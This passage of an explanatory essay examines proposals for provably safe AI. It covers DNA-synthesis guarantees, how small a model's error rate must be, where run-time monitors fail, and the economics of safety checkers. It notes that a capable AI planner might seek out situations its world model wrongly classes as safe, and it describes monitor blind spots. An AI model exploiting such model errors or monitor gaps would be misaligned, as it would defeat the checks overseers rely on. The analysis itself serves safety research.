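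Threat modelling has the same difficulty, because the people who list the threats also rely on a picture of the world and can forget the overflow pipe. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that every strategy for safe AI depends on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. They add that if nobody can model the world accurately enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by other means. This answers the charge that only formal models depend on assumptions, but it doesn't show that writing the assumptions formally is worth the effort.

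Much of a system's risk can lie outside what a proof covers. Andrew Dickson, the critic who brought up the Mars lander, says that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software was responsible for roughly 20 percent of the risk. On those figures, proofs that eliminated every software fault would reduce the failure rate from 50 percent to about 40.

### Predicting harmful DNA or enforcing a list

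DNA synthesis machines make DNA to order, and someone could use one to make a dangerous virus. Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark have proposed building these machines with proofs of safety. The critics took this to mean that a machine would prove each sequence harmless to people. Hatfield-Dodds compared that requirement to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson argued that a precise prediction would require simulating a virus in a human body for years. In 2022, researchers could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

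Ammann replied that a guarantee needs much less than a precise prediction. To show that a virus cannot infect people, a verifier could compare every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells and ask whether any pair could let the virus in. With 30 viral proteins and 3,000 surface proteins, that would be 90,000 comparisons, each involving only a tiny patch of cell membrane. The check is an overapproximation and, as Ammann acknowledges, would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. It covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another, in which someone uses gene-editing tools to insert sequences directly into a cell's DNA.

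Omohundro answered that he and Tegmark had never meant the machine to judge biology. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, the machine would look up each order on that list, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. The model then has to cover the machine's software, its hardware and attempts to tamper with it.

The dispute is partly about two different specifications, and Dalrymple and colleagues give examples of both. In one example, an AI system verifies that a sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a cautious bound, which requires a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. Elsewhere they describe machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Premise 3 is a serious problem for the first specification and hardly applies to the second.

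Enforcing a list has its own problems. A ban on known pathogens would miss new ones. A list of approved sequences would catch those, but a scientist who needed a new sequence would have to wait for the board to approve it. The board would also have to consider whether someone could join several approved pieces into something dangerous. And a customer would need to verify that their machine matches the one described in the proof, which Dickson thinks would require intensive physical inspection.

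### How small the model's error must be

The guarantee weakens with each step at which the model might be wrong. If the chance of error is at most ε per step, the formula from Dalrymple and colleagues gives a confidence of (1 − ε)^n over n steps.

| Chance of error per step (ε) | Confidence over 1,000 steps | Steps before confidence falls to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37% | about 10 |
| 0.0001 | 90% | about 100 |
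| 0.000001 | 99.9% | about 10,000 |

This figure is cautious because it treats every error in the model as a possible accident, and many errors are harmless. But using it requires knowing ε, which is hard to establish from records alone. When εn is small, the confidence is roughly 1 − εn, so a confidence of 99.9 percent requires ε to be at most 0.001/n. To show this from records with 95 percent statistical confidence, engineers need about 3/ε steps, or 3,000n, in which the model was never wrong. For a controller that will run for a year, that means 3,000 years of records, or one year from each of 3,000 similar plants.

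The arithmetic is the same as for fatal crashes in self-driving cars, so a formal model does not remove the need for data, though it can reduce it. Some limits, like the one on the heater, follow from well-tested physics, so engineers need data only for the remaining assumptions, such as whether the tank is full. The evidence can also stay valid when the policy changes. The limit on the heater holds for any controller, whereas test driving has to start again after a software update.

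The second advantage disappears if a new policy leads the system into situations that the old one avoided, as in the reservoir with the overflow pipe. Suppose the model is wrong once in a million steps under the old controller, and the new controller enters the faulty situations a thousand times as often. Confidence over 1,000 steps falls from 99.9 percent to 37 percent with the same model. A capable planner might seek out such situations because the model wrongly classes them as safe. Similarly, the missing rule in Aguilar Martín's board game mattered far more often in games between competent players than in random games. An ε measured in ordinary operation could be far too low for an AI system that gains from the model's mistakes.

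### What run-time monitors can and cannot catch

A run-time monitor can make up for some of these errors. The guarantee depends on the model being right, and the monitor tests this during operation. Monitoring is therefore useful even with a guarantee, though one critic, who called it an excellent idea, said it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had one.

If a monitor catches 99 percent of the model's errors in time, and the fallback is safe, an ε of 0.001 effectively becomes 0.00001. Confidence over 1,000 steps then rises from 37 percent to 99 percent, but the difficult part is catching the errors in time.

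The water in the tank must stay below 50 degrees. The model assumes that its temperature rises by at most 3 degrees a minute, but when the tank is half empty it can rise by 4. If the water is at 30 degrees when the heater comes on, the monitor reads 34 a minute later, detects that the model is wrong and cuts the power with 16 degrees to spare. If the water starts at 46, the monitor detects the same error a minute later, but the water has already reached 50.

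Engineers can allow for this with a backup controller, as in the simplex architecture for cars. In the version Ammann describes, the verifier looks only about two steps ahead to check that the backup could still recover. The proofs are easier because they cover a much shorter time. In the tank example, heating would have to stop early enough for the tank to stay safe through one bad minute. But the backup also needs a model, and an error shared by both models could make the backup fail. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues would give the backup a smaller specification and a model with weaker assumptions.

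A monitor can't observe some errors. In the reservoir example, the model was wrong about the switch room, and without a water sensor there, the monitor would register only a level that rose as predicted. A monitor on a DNA machine can't recall a sequence that has already left the laboratory, and bad advice may cause harm months later. Zou points out that a car that detects a drop in visibility must also determine what that means for safe operation. A monitor is most useful where sensors measure the relevant quantities, harm develops slowly and the system has a safe way to stop. Hand-written models are also easiest to build under those conditions.

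### When the unchecked system earns more

Even an adequate model may go unused. Hatfield-Dodds argues that replacing general AI with explicit, verified software would be uncompetitive, because such software won't outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. He would gladly use verified software wherever it does perform better, but he expects other work to remain, and people will still have to deal with its risks.

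A checker is a milder proposal because it leaves the learned system in place, but it still costs money. Suppose an unchecked AI system earns a company $100,000 a day. A checker that rejects a fifth of its useful plans and costs $5,000 a day to run would reduce this to $75,000. Suppose also that the unchecked system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of an accident costing $1 billion, which the checker would prevent. The expected loss is $100,000 a day, which cancels out the unchecked system's earnings. But if the company would pay only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $10,000 a day, so it expects to keep $90,000 without the checker, compared with $75,000 with it.

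This objection doesn't depend on premise 3, since the checker in the example works perfectly. It also differs from Sutton's argument, in which the weaker method loses because it performs worse at the task. Here the company's accounts leave out most of what the safer method achieves.

Governments can change the calculation by making companies pay for more of the damage or by requiring the check. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of sufficiently dangerous systems to have to demonstrate safety, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. But a requirement may not reach everyone who can modify a system. Hatfield-Dodds notes that a trivial loop is enough to turn an AI tool that gives advice into an agent that acts on it, so someone else can remove a restriction that a careful company has built in. ARIA reached a similar conclusion about gatekeepers when it turned to cybersecurity.

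The economic objection is weakest where companies already have to pay for evidence of safety. For example, seL4 and its proof cost less per line of code than a rule of thumb estimates for conventional certification. A company that needs certification could save money by using a formal model, while one that can release its product without evidence of safety would only be adding a cost.
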